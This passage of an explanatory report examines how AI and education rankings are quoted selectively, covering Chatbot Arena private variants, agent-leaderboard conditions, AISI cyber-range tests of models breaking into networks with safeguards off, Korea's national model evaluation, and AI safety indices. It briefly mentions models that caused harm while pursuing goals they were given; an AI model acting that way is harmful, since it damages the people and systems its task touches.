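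This meets the definition of selective use. The OECD had published the warning with the results, and given that warning, the results don't support the claim of a steep nine-year fall. England's performance may still have declined, because a bad baseline doesn't rule out a change. According to a review by the University of London's Institute of Education, which Dilnot cited, the decline was hard to treat as statistically robust and a rival international test contradicted it.

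Schleicher told Tes that Gove's data were "a little bit dodgy" but that the more important lesson was the United Kingdom's failure to improve as other systems had. That argument could support many of the same reforms without relying on the results from 2000. Ofsted, Wilshaw's inspectorate, instead repeated the mistake of using those results when it replied that England's average had fallen "particularly between 2000 and 2006".

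### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The 2000 result and its fault were both public, but readers of Chatbot Arena could not see some of its results. Singh and colleagues examined two million contests between 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies could enter several versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions in the arena in the months before it released Llama 4 in 2025, plus 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10, the small company Reka had one, and no university laboratory had any.

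Publishing the best of several scores overstates a model's quality even if the versions are identical, because the highest score probably benefited from luck. Suppose that N versions are equally good and that each score has a standard error of s. On average, the highest score will be too high by 0.56s if N is 2, by about 1.5s if it is 10, and by about 2s if it is 27. With a margin of plus or minus 20 points, s is about 10, so the highest of 27 scores would be about 20 points too high. Users would then appear to prefer the model to an equally good rival 53% of the time. This small advantage is enough to overtake several models where scores are close.

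Singh and colleagues tried this on the arena itself. They entered the same small model twice without telling the operators, and the two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The difference is well within the margins of error, so a company that published only the 1069 would have gained four places by luck. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is just large enough to be statistically significant.

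"The Leaderboard Illusion" gives inconsistent estimates of how much a company could gain by testing several versions of a model. In one place, a simulation of 10 versions adds about 100 points to the best score, and in another, 20 versions add about 50, even though more versions cannot add less if everything else is the same. The lower estimate implies that versions typically differ from their average by about 27 points, and the higher one implies about 65. The lower estimate fits the paper's experiment better, because the two versions of the larger model were only 38 points apart.

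Trying several versions and keeping the best is also ordinary product development. If users really prefer one version and the company releases it, customers get the better model, and the part of the higher score that reflects this preference is deserved. New votes after the release would gradually remove the part due to luck, as long as the operators don't count the old ones. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use, so the score may have described a product that nobody could buy.

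The companies with the most models in the arena also got the most data from it. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download shared 29.7%. This was partly because the operators showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while Reka's never took part in more than 3.3%. A company that ran its own model also saw every request it received, whereas a developer whose model ran on someone else's service could ask for only a fifth of the data.

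That data is valuable for training. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions that resembles the arena's. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no arena data and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its performance on other tasks improved little. This amounts to training to the test, and it suggests that an arena score partly measures familiarity with the arena's users. The experiment doesn't show that any company trained its models this way, only that doing so would have raised their scores.

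Comparisons over time were unreliable too. Singh and colleagues found that the operators had, without announcing it, almost stopped showing 205 models, though the official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model's score comes from old opponents and old requests, so if users have since begun asking for different things, that score is no longer comparable with a new model's.

The study discloses a possible bias. Eight of the 13 people who wrote it worked at Cohere, whose models were on the leaderboard, and they began the work after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. Their motives don't affect the counts of private versions and contests. The leaderboard's operators had promised in December 2024 to show models at a consistent rate. When the study came out, they rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that a company is not treated unfairly just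 because another one submits more models. That is a reasonable answer to a company that knew it could submit more, but it doesn't help readers of the leaderboard, who could not tell whether a score was the only one or the best of 27.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score and limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. Their data end in April 2025, and Arena has changed its methods many times since, so the shares and rates above may no longer be accurate.

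When a company quoted its best Arena score, the selection had happened before publication, as it did with England's unreported analysis of non-response. The company's other scores had never been published, so quoting the best one was not selective use in the sense defined earlier. Politicians and journalists can be asked to quote published caveats, but the remedy here has to come from Arena's operators and the companies, because only they could have disclosed the private scores.

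### The model, its tools and its budget

The conditions of a test matter more for AI agents than for pupils, who all get about the same two hours. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps. It needs software that gives it instructions and tools and decides when it should stop. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) argues that an agent's score therefore reflects the whole setup, including the budget and the method of judging success. To credit the score to the model alone, an evaluator must test several models with the same software, and each model with several kinds of software.

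Imaginary success rates for two models show how the ranking can go wrong:

| | Software 1 | Software 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 60% |
| Model Y | 74% | 65% |

Model Y is better with either software. But if the makers of X submit it with Software 1 and the makers of Y use Software 2, the leaderboard will show X ahead by 70% to 65%. Someone choosing between the two finished products should still buy X, but the leaderboard would mislead someone who already has the software and needs a model to put in it, because they should choose Y.

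The choice of judge can also change which model ranks first. Huang found that on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark for agents that use websites, human experts judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most successful, while an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, chose GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the problem is not limited to them. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, scores were also 18 to 20 points higher when agents had to succeed at least once in four tries rather than on a single try. A different system could rank first when cost was considered as well as success.

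Budget affects any test in which an agent can keep working until its budget runs out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. For The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, it published the average number of steps each model completed as a curve against the amount of text the model had processed. The curve shows whether a model would probably have got further with a larger budget. A single score can't show this, and two models with the same score may have had very different budgets. AISI also noted that it had run some models 15 times on the smaller budget but five times on the larger one, so parts of some curves are less certain than others.

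Giving every model the same software and budget would make the comparison fairer, but not completely fair. Software written for one company's models may work badly with another's, and a budget that is generous for a fast model may be too small for a slower one that would eventually succeed.

### The December 2026 cyber evaluation

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a result with many such conditions. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every run they completed, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The range had stronger security than earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

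In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run. That choice is selective but hardly misleading, since a company that can't stop an intruder in 15 hours is vulnerable either way. The safeguards were off, a condition disclosed in the line below the headline.

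Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions more fully. Most made the task easier than a real attack would be, but some probably made it harder:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Easier than with the public product |
| Nobody was watching the network or responding | Easier than against a staffed security team |
| A setup error gave the models extra access | Easier than AISI had intended |
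| One standard Windows protection was off, and updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully protected network |
| The network was small and new, with no neglected old systems | Probably harder than at many companies |
| No person guided the models | Harder than for a skilled attacker using them |

These conditions undermine some conclusions but not others. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, so they don't show that members of the public can now use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into companies. They are still relevant to what would happen if someone got round the safeguards or stole the model.

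The lack of defenders matters more, because a security team might have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of activity and shut it out. A test without such a team cannot show how often that would happen. AISI had stated the same limit for its earlier ranges, which also lacked defensive software. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its machines, which removes only part of that limit. Having no defenders is also realistic for some victims, since many small firms have nobody watching their network at night.

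The setup error is the most awkward of the conditions because it affects what the test was for. The models were supposed to break into the outer machines before they could reach the protected ones inside, but a mistake in the network let them skip that stage. The result therefore shows that they could defeat the inner defences, which were the hardened part, but not that they could have got in from the intended starting point. To defeat those defences, they reused known approaches and worked out new ones.

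The conclusion that the newer models are much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol holds despite nearly all the conditions. AISI switched off the safeguards for all three models, and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the same setup error and absence of defenders. Conditions that apply to every model can make all the scores too high, but they can't easily explain why one model always failed and the others always succeeded. Chance can't easily explain this either, since 12 successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

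Comparison with earlier tests supports this, although the ranges differ. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on a harder network. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

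AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber capability. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of the network, told organisations in response that the risk had changed for all of them. That advice holds even if the models can't beat a staffed security team, because an attack that once took skilled people days may soon cost a few hundred dollars. The conditions of the test do little to weaken that reasoning. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which would need a different test.

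## Who cites AI rankings, and what they leave out

Researchers have counted how often politicians and newspapers cite PISA and what they cite it for. There is much less direct evidence on how AI rankings are cited. Sadeghi and colleagues found little earlier research on how leaderboards affect even computer scientists' everyday work, and their own study consists of eight interviews. Government use is fairly well documented for one South Korean programme, because a ministry quoted a ranking, used it to decide which companies to support, and then published its marks.

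### Korea's aim of third place

South Korea has made a rank a national goal, as Australia did with PISA. The government's plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*). *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that a separate project, launched in June 2025, supports Korean-built models meant to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

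In August 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT planned to drop one of the four teams left in the project, which were led by SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-ups Upstage and Motif Technologies. The ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the teams' models. On the Intelligence Index, then at version 4.1.1, Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Kim (2026) reported in *Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* that Motif led on six of the nine tests. Its overall lead therefore did not depend on one or two strong subscores.

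The ministry cited outside assessments twice in August. On 11 August it announced that Epoch AI had put all four models on its list of notable ones (김, 2026, *독파모 4개 팀 모두 해냈다…美 에포크AI '주목할 모델' 선정*). A week later it eliminated Motif, on the same day that it said Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and was the best from any country except the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said that the gap with the world's top models had narrowed since the first round, "further strengthening Korea's position" as one of the three leading AI powers.

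Third place doesn't show the distance to first. On 2 September the third-ranked model on the index scored 62, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Motif's score of 47 is 76% of that, and the three models the ministry kept are at 50% to 60%. The ministry may measure its 95% target some other way, and half the score doesn't mean half the ability, but these figures suggest that the project isn't close to its goal.

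Ryu's claim that Korea is third is not selective use, because a country can be third and still be a long way behind. It would have been different if Ryu had said that Korea had almost caught up. The claim that the gap had narrowed is harder to judge, because Lee's account of the briefing gives no figures for the gap at either date, and Artificial Analysis had moved from version 4 of the index to version 4.1.1 in between.

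On other counts, third place looks further behind the top two. *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (吳, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index credits the United States with 59 notable models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* gives Stanford's figure for Korea as five. A minister who quotes Artificial Analysis and ignores Stanford has chosen sources narrowly, which is a different fault from selective use.

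Artificial Analysis itself cautions that its index is mainly text-based and in English, which makes it an odd basis for choosing a national model for Korea. Someone who cites tenth place as proof that Motif's model is the best one for Korean users leaves out that caveat. The ministry did not treat the ranking as proof of this. It gave the index 25 points out of 100 and another 15 to a benchmark from a Korean government agency, on which SK Telecom came first.

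Before the decision, one official also gave a fair account of the index, which had just put Motif ahead. The official told a reporter that the final evaluation had to include the verdicts of experts and users as well as the benchmarks. The ministry was also checking whether any model had been tuned too closely to particular tests, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026). Artificial Analysis later told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

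### First on the index, last overall

At the briefing on 18 August, Ryu said that the teams were very close in every category and that it was hard to call any one category decisive (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). The ministry named only the three surviving teams that day, and two days later it named the leader in each category. It published every team's marks on 27 August, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The table combines the index scores with the marks from *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

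| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif appears to have been eliminated because of its low mark from users. If users had given it the 18.1 they gave Upstage, its total would have been 69.8, and LG would have gone out instead. Raising Motif's mark from the experts to that of the next lowest team would not have saved it.

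Ryu had declined to give this detail, saying that people might read the differences in unintended ways and harm the company. Anyone who repeated Ryu's summary before 27 August was not using the results selectively, because the marks were not yet public. As with England's unpublished analysis of non-response, any fault lay with whoever held the data.

Users' marks came from two panels, one of AI professionals (15 points) and one of 185 members of the public (10 points). Ryu said the public's marks had not affected the outcome. Motif, a start-up competing with two of the country's best-known companies, reasonably asked whether the testers had known whose model they were using.

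Motif also complained that converting the index scores had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points in the evaluation, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). Converting a 100-point scale to a 25-point one divides every gap by four. The complaint still has some force, because no model came anywhere near 100. In practice, the index could move the teams only about four points apart, while the user test, also worth 25, moved them five.

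The ministry could instead have given the best index score the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion. Motif would then have had a total of about 79 points and LG about 77.5, so the ministry would have eliminated LG. But if it had scaled every other part of the evaluation the same way, Motif would still have come last, by less than a point. The elimination therefore depended on the scoring rule as well as on the models. The ministry says it agreed the rules with the teams beforehand and that none objected to the final version.

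Motif was correctly described as both "tenth in the world" and "last of four", but few people who heard either description would have learned any of this. An investor who heard only that Motif was tenth would have missed that users liked the model least, while one who heard only that it was last might have concluded that it was technically weak.

### Three, 12 or 26 points behind

Officials often want to know how far one country's models are behind another's, and a composite index can show several different gaps in the same week. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new one.

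The same models were now scored on a different set of tests. Version 5 added a set of scientific research tasks, on which Kimi scored 34% and the best model 63%. It also replaced three tests with harder or revised ones and dropped three others. Kimi still ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Removing easy questions from a test almost always widens the gaps between models. The new index includes 40 research problems in physics. Artificial Analysis started with 70 and removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Kimi 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models would have solved all 30 of the removed problems, the gap on the full 70 would be about 15 points. Removing questions that every leading model gets right is sensible when the aim is to separate the leaders, but the resulting gap is a poor measure of how much the models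 differ on ordinary work.

Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, and the best models with downloadable weights scored 32, which gives a third figure, a gap of 26 points. A Chinese official could have quoted 3 points as a sign of near parity in late October, and an American official could have quoted 26 points as proof of a commanding lead. Artificial Analysis published all three figures together and explained the differences. An official who cited the move from 3 to 12 points as evidence that China was falling behind would meet all the conditions for selective use.

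Journalists have trouble keeping up with such changes. On 29 October, two days after the new version came out, 송 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Kimi was fourth in the world with 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 53. In the new version, version 5, Kimi had 46 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57. The article was accurate about the old index and may have been written before the change. Its headline was also more balanced than most, describing Kimi as cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5 but slower and more long-winded.

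Artificial Analysis has good reasons for changing the tests in its index. In an earlier update, on 4 September, it removed a science test on which models had stopped improving and gave more weight to private questions, which developers can't train their models on (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It had delayed changes during several big launches to keep the index stable. The update came 17 days after Motif's elimination, and Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron denied any connection (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*).

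### Meta's claim for Muse Wonder

Companies choose which results to announce, so selective use is most likely to appear in their claims. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta said they delivered "state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks", and that the series had the best results on key benchmarks for agents, memory and coding. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.

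These statements can both be true. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after Meta made its claim, so Meta could not have taken it into account. The score of 44 is also for Muse Wonder alone, while Meta's claim includes Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in October, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58.

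The 56 and the 44 are not comparable either, because Artificial Analysis changed the index between them. On version 5, the top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the sixth scored 50. Muse Wonder Full can therefore have scored at most 50 then, and the two Meta models may be closer than the published figures suggest. The same problem could make Meta seem to be going backwards, because an earlier and less capable model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 62 in September, when the index was easier.

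The two claims also concern different abilities. Meta's claim was about agents that carry out personal and office tasks, while half of the Intelligence Index tests science and general knowledge, so a model can lead on those tasks and still be well behind on the index. Artificial Analysis' subscores give Meta's claim some support, since Muse Wonder Full had the best score of any model, 33%, on a test of reasoning about long PDF documents. But other companies' models led the two remaining tests of office work and both tests of coding.

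Six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests, so all five companies could truthfully have announced a state-of-the-art result on the same day.

Some of Meta's evidence comes from its own tests. *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Muse Wonder scored 85.6 on MemoryBench, an internal Meta benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 81.4. The site did not find the number of questions in Meta's description of the benchmark. If each question is marked right or wrong and the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a 4.1-point lead at this level becomes statistically significant at about 630 questions. With 200 questions, it could easily be luck.

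Meta did acknowledge that two models with similar benchmark scores can differ in how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. It plotted its models' results on the kinds of task it had trained them for against their results on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which is useful evidence that the gains were not limited to the tasks Meta had targeted. But both are Meta models, so the comparison can't show how either would rank against a competitor's.

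Meta's announcement is not clearly selective by the definition used for PISA. It limited the claim to certain kinds of task, compared the models with competitors' on a broad set of tests, and linked to a longer report. The Intelligence Index is a separate assessment, so omitting it was a choice of sources. A salesperson who shortened the claim to "Muse Wonder is state of the art" would be using it selectively, because the original sentence includes the limits. A customer should also check which model is on offer. At launch, Meta sold programmers access to Muse Wonder for use in their own products, but kept Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its coding tool.

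Motif was fairly careful when it announced its own ranking, a month before its elimination. 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*, reports that the company placed itself in the top three among open models, with 44 points. Motif tied for third with two Chinese models, and it named both of them and the two models ahead. It also stressed that the score was for a preview version, and the final version scored 3 points more. Its estimate that it was three to five months behind the world's leaders is more doubtful, because an index score alone doesn't give a gap in months.

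Many models let the user choose how much effort they put into a task, and a single score can also hide which setting produced it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, one point below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort. The maximum setting for Opus cost about ten times as much per task as the low one. A company that advertises the 58 without the setting leaves out that the score came from a setting many of its customers will seldom use.

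Two announcements can't show how common selective claims are. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can create an illusion of all-round ability by highlighting the tasks their models do well on. It also argues that a test's makers can tilt a comparison by choosing the questions. If two models each solve half of all possible tasks, but the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first will seem far better. The paper doesn't count how often either of these things happens, and it promotes an alternative testing system of its own.

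### Eight computer scientists

The people who choose models may pay less attention to rankings than the companies that announce them. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers about how they picked a model. Three worked on language processing, two on how people interact with computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study.

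Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. One put the share at 90%. They trusted their peers more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies selling the models. Many also tried models themselves and stopped looking once they found one that was good enough.

In the study, all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as a rough guide, the paradox its title refers to. One compared a ranking to "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Seven knew that developers could tune a model to a fixed benchmark, and one mentioned Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena.

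The study's counts make the paradox look smaller. Its chart records this combination of distrust and use for only six of the eight participants, and shows only three using leaderboards to narrow down their options. Five had barely heard of leaderboards, and it is hard to see how they could have kept using them, so the finding may describe about three people.

All eight interviewees preferred arenas to fixed benchmarks, mostly because they found users' own requests and votes easier to understand than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. But this result has a similar weakness, because the interviewer had shown them a guide to both during the conversation, and those who had never used a leaderboard were giving a first impression.

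The pressure to cite rankings depended on the field. All three language researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models, and one had to explain why a university group had not used a larger model it couldn't afford. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Researchers may therefore name the top-ranked model in a paper to satisfy reviewers, so the mention is weak evidence that they believe the ranking.

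Seven participants asked for leaderboards to include costs, five asked for results by type of task, and some wanted confidence intervals. Arena and Artificial Analysis already publish some of this, including the cost per task, so some participants may not have known where to look. These requests are the closest the study comes to evidence of unread findings. Other participants wanted finer detail than any leaderboard offered, such as a breakdown of what "vision" covers.

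Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed only eight researchers, of whom five had little awareness of leaderboards and seven relied on peers. Even if the eight had been drawn at random, these counts would be compatible with anything from about 24% to 91% of all such researchers having little awareness of leaderboards, and from 47% to more than 99% relying on peers. But the sample wasn't random. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited through one Canadian university and through participants' contacts, and the person who conducted and analysed every interview already knew some of the participants. None of the eight was a professor, a company buyer or an official. Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim that the results apply more widely, and they call for larger surveys and for studies that track what people actually choose.

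### What developers choose

Some data exist on which models developers choose, but they don't record what the developers read beforehand. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, describes a count of 1,845 models that Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were adaptations of Chinese models, 35.9% of American ones and 14.9% of Korean ones. One Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen, accounted for 46.8% of the total.

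No Qwen model was among the top five open models on the Intelligence Index in July, according to Motif's announcement. If developers had simply taken the highest-ranked open model, they would have chosen Kimi or GLM. The report behind the count attributes the appeal of Chinese models to low cost and adaptability, which fits what the eight computer scientists said about cost and about settling for a good-enough model.

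Korean developers may still pay attention to rankings. The models at the top of the index are often very large. Motif's, for example, has 314 billion parameters, far more than most people can adapt on their own machines. A developer who needed a small model might well have checked a ranking of small models and found Qwen at the top.

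## Rankings of AI safety

Safety rankings cover both what companies do and how their models respond, and a company can do badly on one and well on the other. In a July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave Alibaba Cloud a D-. According to the same report, Alibaba's Qwen model had the best score of the eight models tested on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark for harmful answers.

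### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, from benchmark scores to whistleblower protection. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. "Existential safety" means preparing for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

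The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

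| Company | Score | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | D- | F |
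| Mistral | 0.33 | not graded | F | F | F |

The letter grades depend on a rounding rule. A B- is worth 2.7 and a D- is worth 0.7. The institute rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+ and xAI's 0.65 becomes an F. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B- and leave Mistral as the only company with an F. The two findings that made headlines, that no company got more than a C+ and that three failed, would no longer hold.

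Some of the companies' scores are also very close. If five experts grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by one step, such as from D to D+, its overall score rises by 0.3/(5 × 6), or 0.01, which is the entire difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

The institute's main caveat is that companies control most of the evidence. It can't always distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It calls benchmark results "a floor" because they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots.

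A few indicators also depend on the institute's view of what safety requires. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Someone who opposes such a ban could reasonably deny that a company is less safe for not endorsing it. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators.

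### Grading models' answers

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Its official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction and unqualified medical advice. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules.

Most of the grades in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* are relative to a reference system, made by combining the results of the two best small models with downloadable weights.

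| Grade | Responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |

Of the 15 systems in the English results, four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was rated Excellent. These are models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the grades don't measure what companies sell now. A grade can also depend on what is added to the model. Mistral Large was rated Fair on its own and Good with a filter on its output.

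The order also changed with the language. In English, Google's small Gemma 2 model received a grade of Very Good and the filtered Mistral Large received Good. In MLCommons' French results, the grades were reversed.

MLCommons warns that its safety test uses artificial prompts, covers only single exchanges rather than long conversations, and produces results with substantial uncertainty. It adds that the test has only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe.

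Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces the newest of these rankings, a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Its score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. The harmful requests concern things that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response more often depends on judgement or context.

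One reason Artificial Analysis gives for the index is that models have recently caused harm while pursuing goals they had been given. But a test of refusals can't detect an agent that accepts a harmless task and does damage along the way. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a first step and lists malicious use of tools among the risks it plans to add.

The index also tests closed models through their developers' services but open models without added safety filters, because an attacker could run open models that way. A company that adds its own filter to an open model may therefore get a safer product than the score suggests.

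### Ranks and thresholds

A ranking can help a buyer choose between two acceptable models. But a hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot talk to patients at all, or a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, needs to know whether the model is safe enough, and the top-ranked model may not be. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI share the highest grade for existential safety, but that grade is a D+, and the panel found that neither had an explicit strategy.

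A rank can also hide a decline, as in PISA. OpenAI was second in both editions of the index, but its grade fell from C+ to C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, partly because its grade improved and partly because xAI and Z.ai did worse. The comparison is inexact because the institute added two indicators and one expert between the editions.

Letter grades avoid this problem only if each letter has a fixed meaning. The institute asks its experts to apply absolute standards, which is why the top company can get a C+. Still, a C+ doesn't indicate a particular level of risk the way PISA's Level 2 indicates particular things a pupil can do.

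On AILuminate, the grade of an unchanged model can change because it is graded relative to a reference system. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of its responses and the reference system does so in 2.2%, which earns the model a grade of Very Good. If better small models come out and the reference system's rate falls to 0.6%, the same model becomes Fair. The new grade is useful to a buyer choosing among many models, but the risk to the model's users is the same.

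Only the Excellent grade has a fixed threshold, which is 0.1%. Even that would allow about 1,000 bad responses to a million hazardous requests, and it is hard to confirm for a single hazard. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n prompts without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If 12,000 prompts are split evenly among 12 hazards, a model that never fails on the 1,000 prompts for one hazard could still have a true failure rate of 0.3% on it. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts for that hazard.

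### Rare but grave failures

An average treats all failures alike, although helping someone build a biological weapon is much worse than writing an insult. Suppose that testers give two models 10,000 harmful requests, 100 of which are in the gravest category:

| | Failures on 9,900 ordinary requests | Failures on 100 grave requests | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 99 (1%) | 10 (10%) | 109 (1.1%) |
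| Model Q | 198 (2%) | 1 (1%) | 199 (2.0%) |

Model P fails about half as often as Model Q overall but ten times as often on the gravest requests. If a grave failure is k times as bad as an ordinary one, the total harm is 99 + 10k for P and 198 + k for Q. P is more dangerous if k is more than 11, and few people would put k that low for biological weapons. With a reference rate of 2.2%, AILuminate would grade P Very Good and Q only Good. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so a company that quoted only P's overall grade would be using the result selectively.

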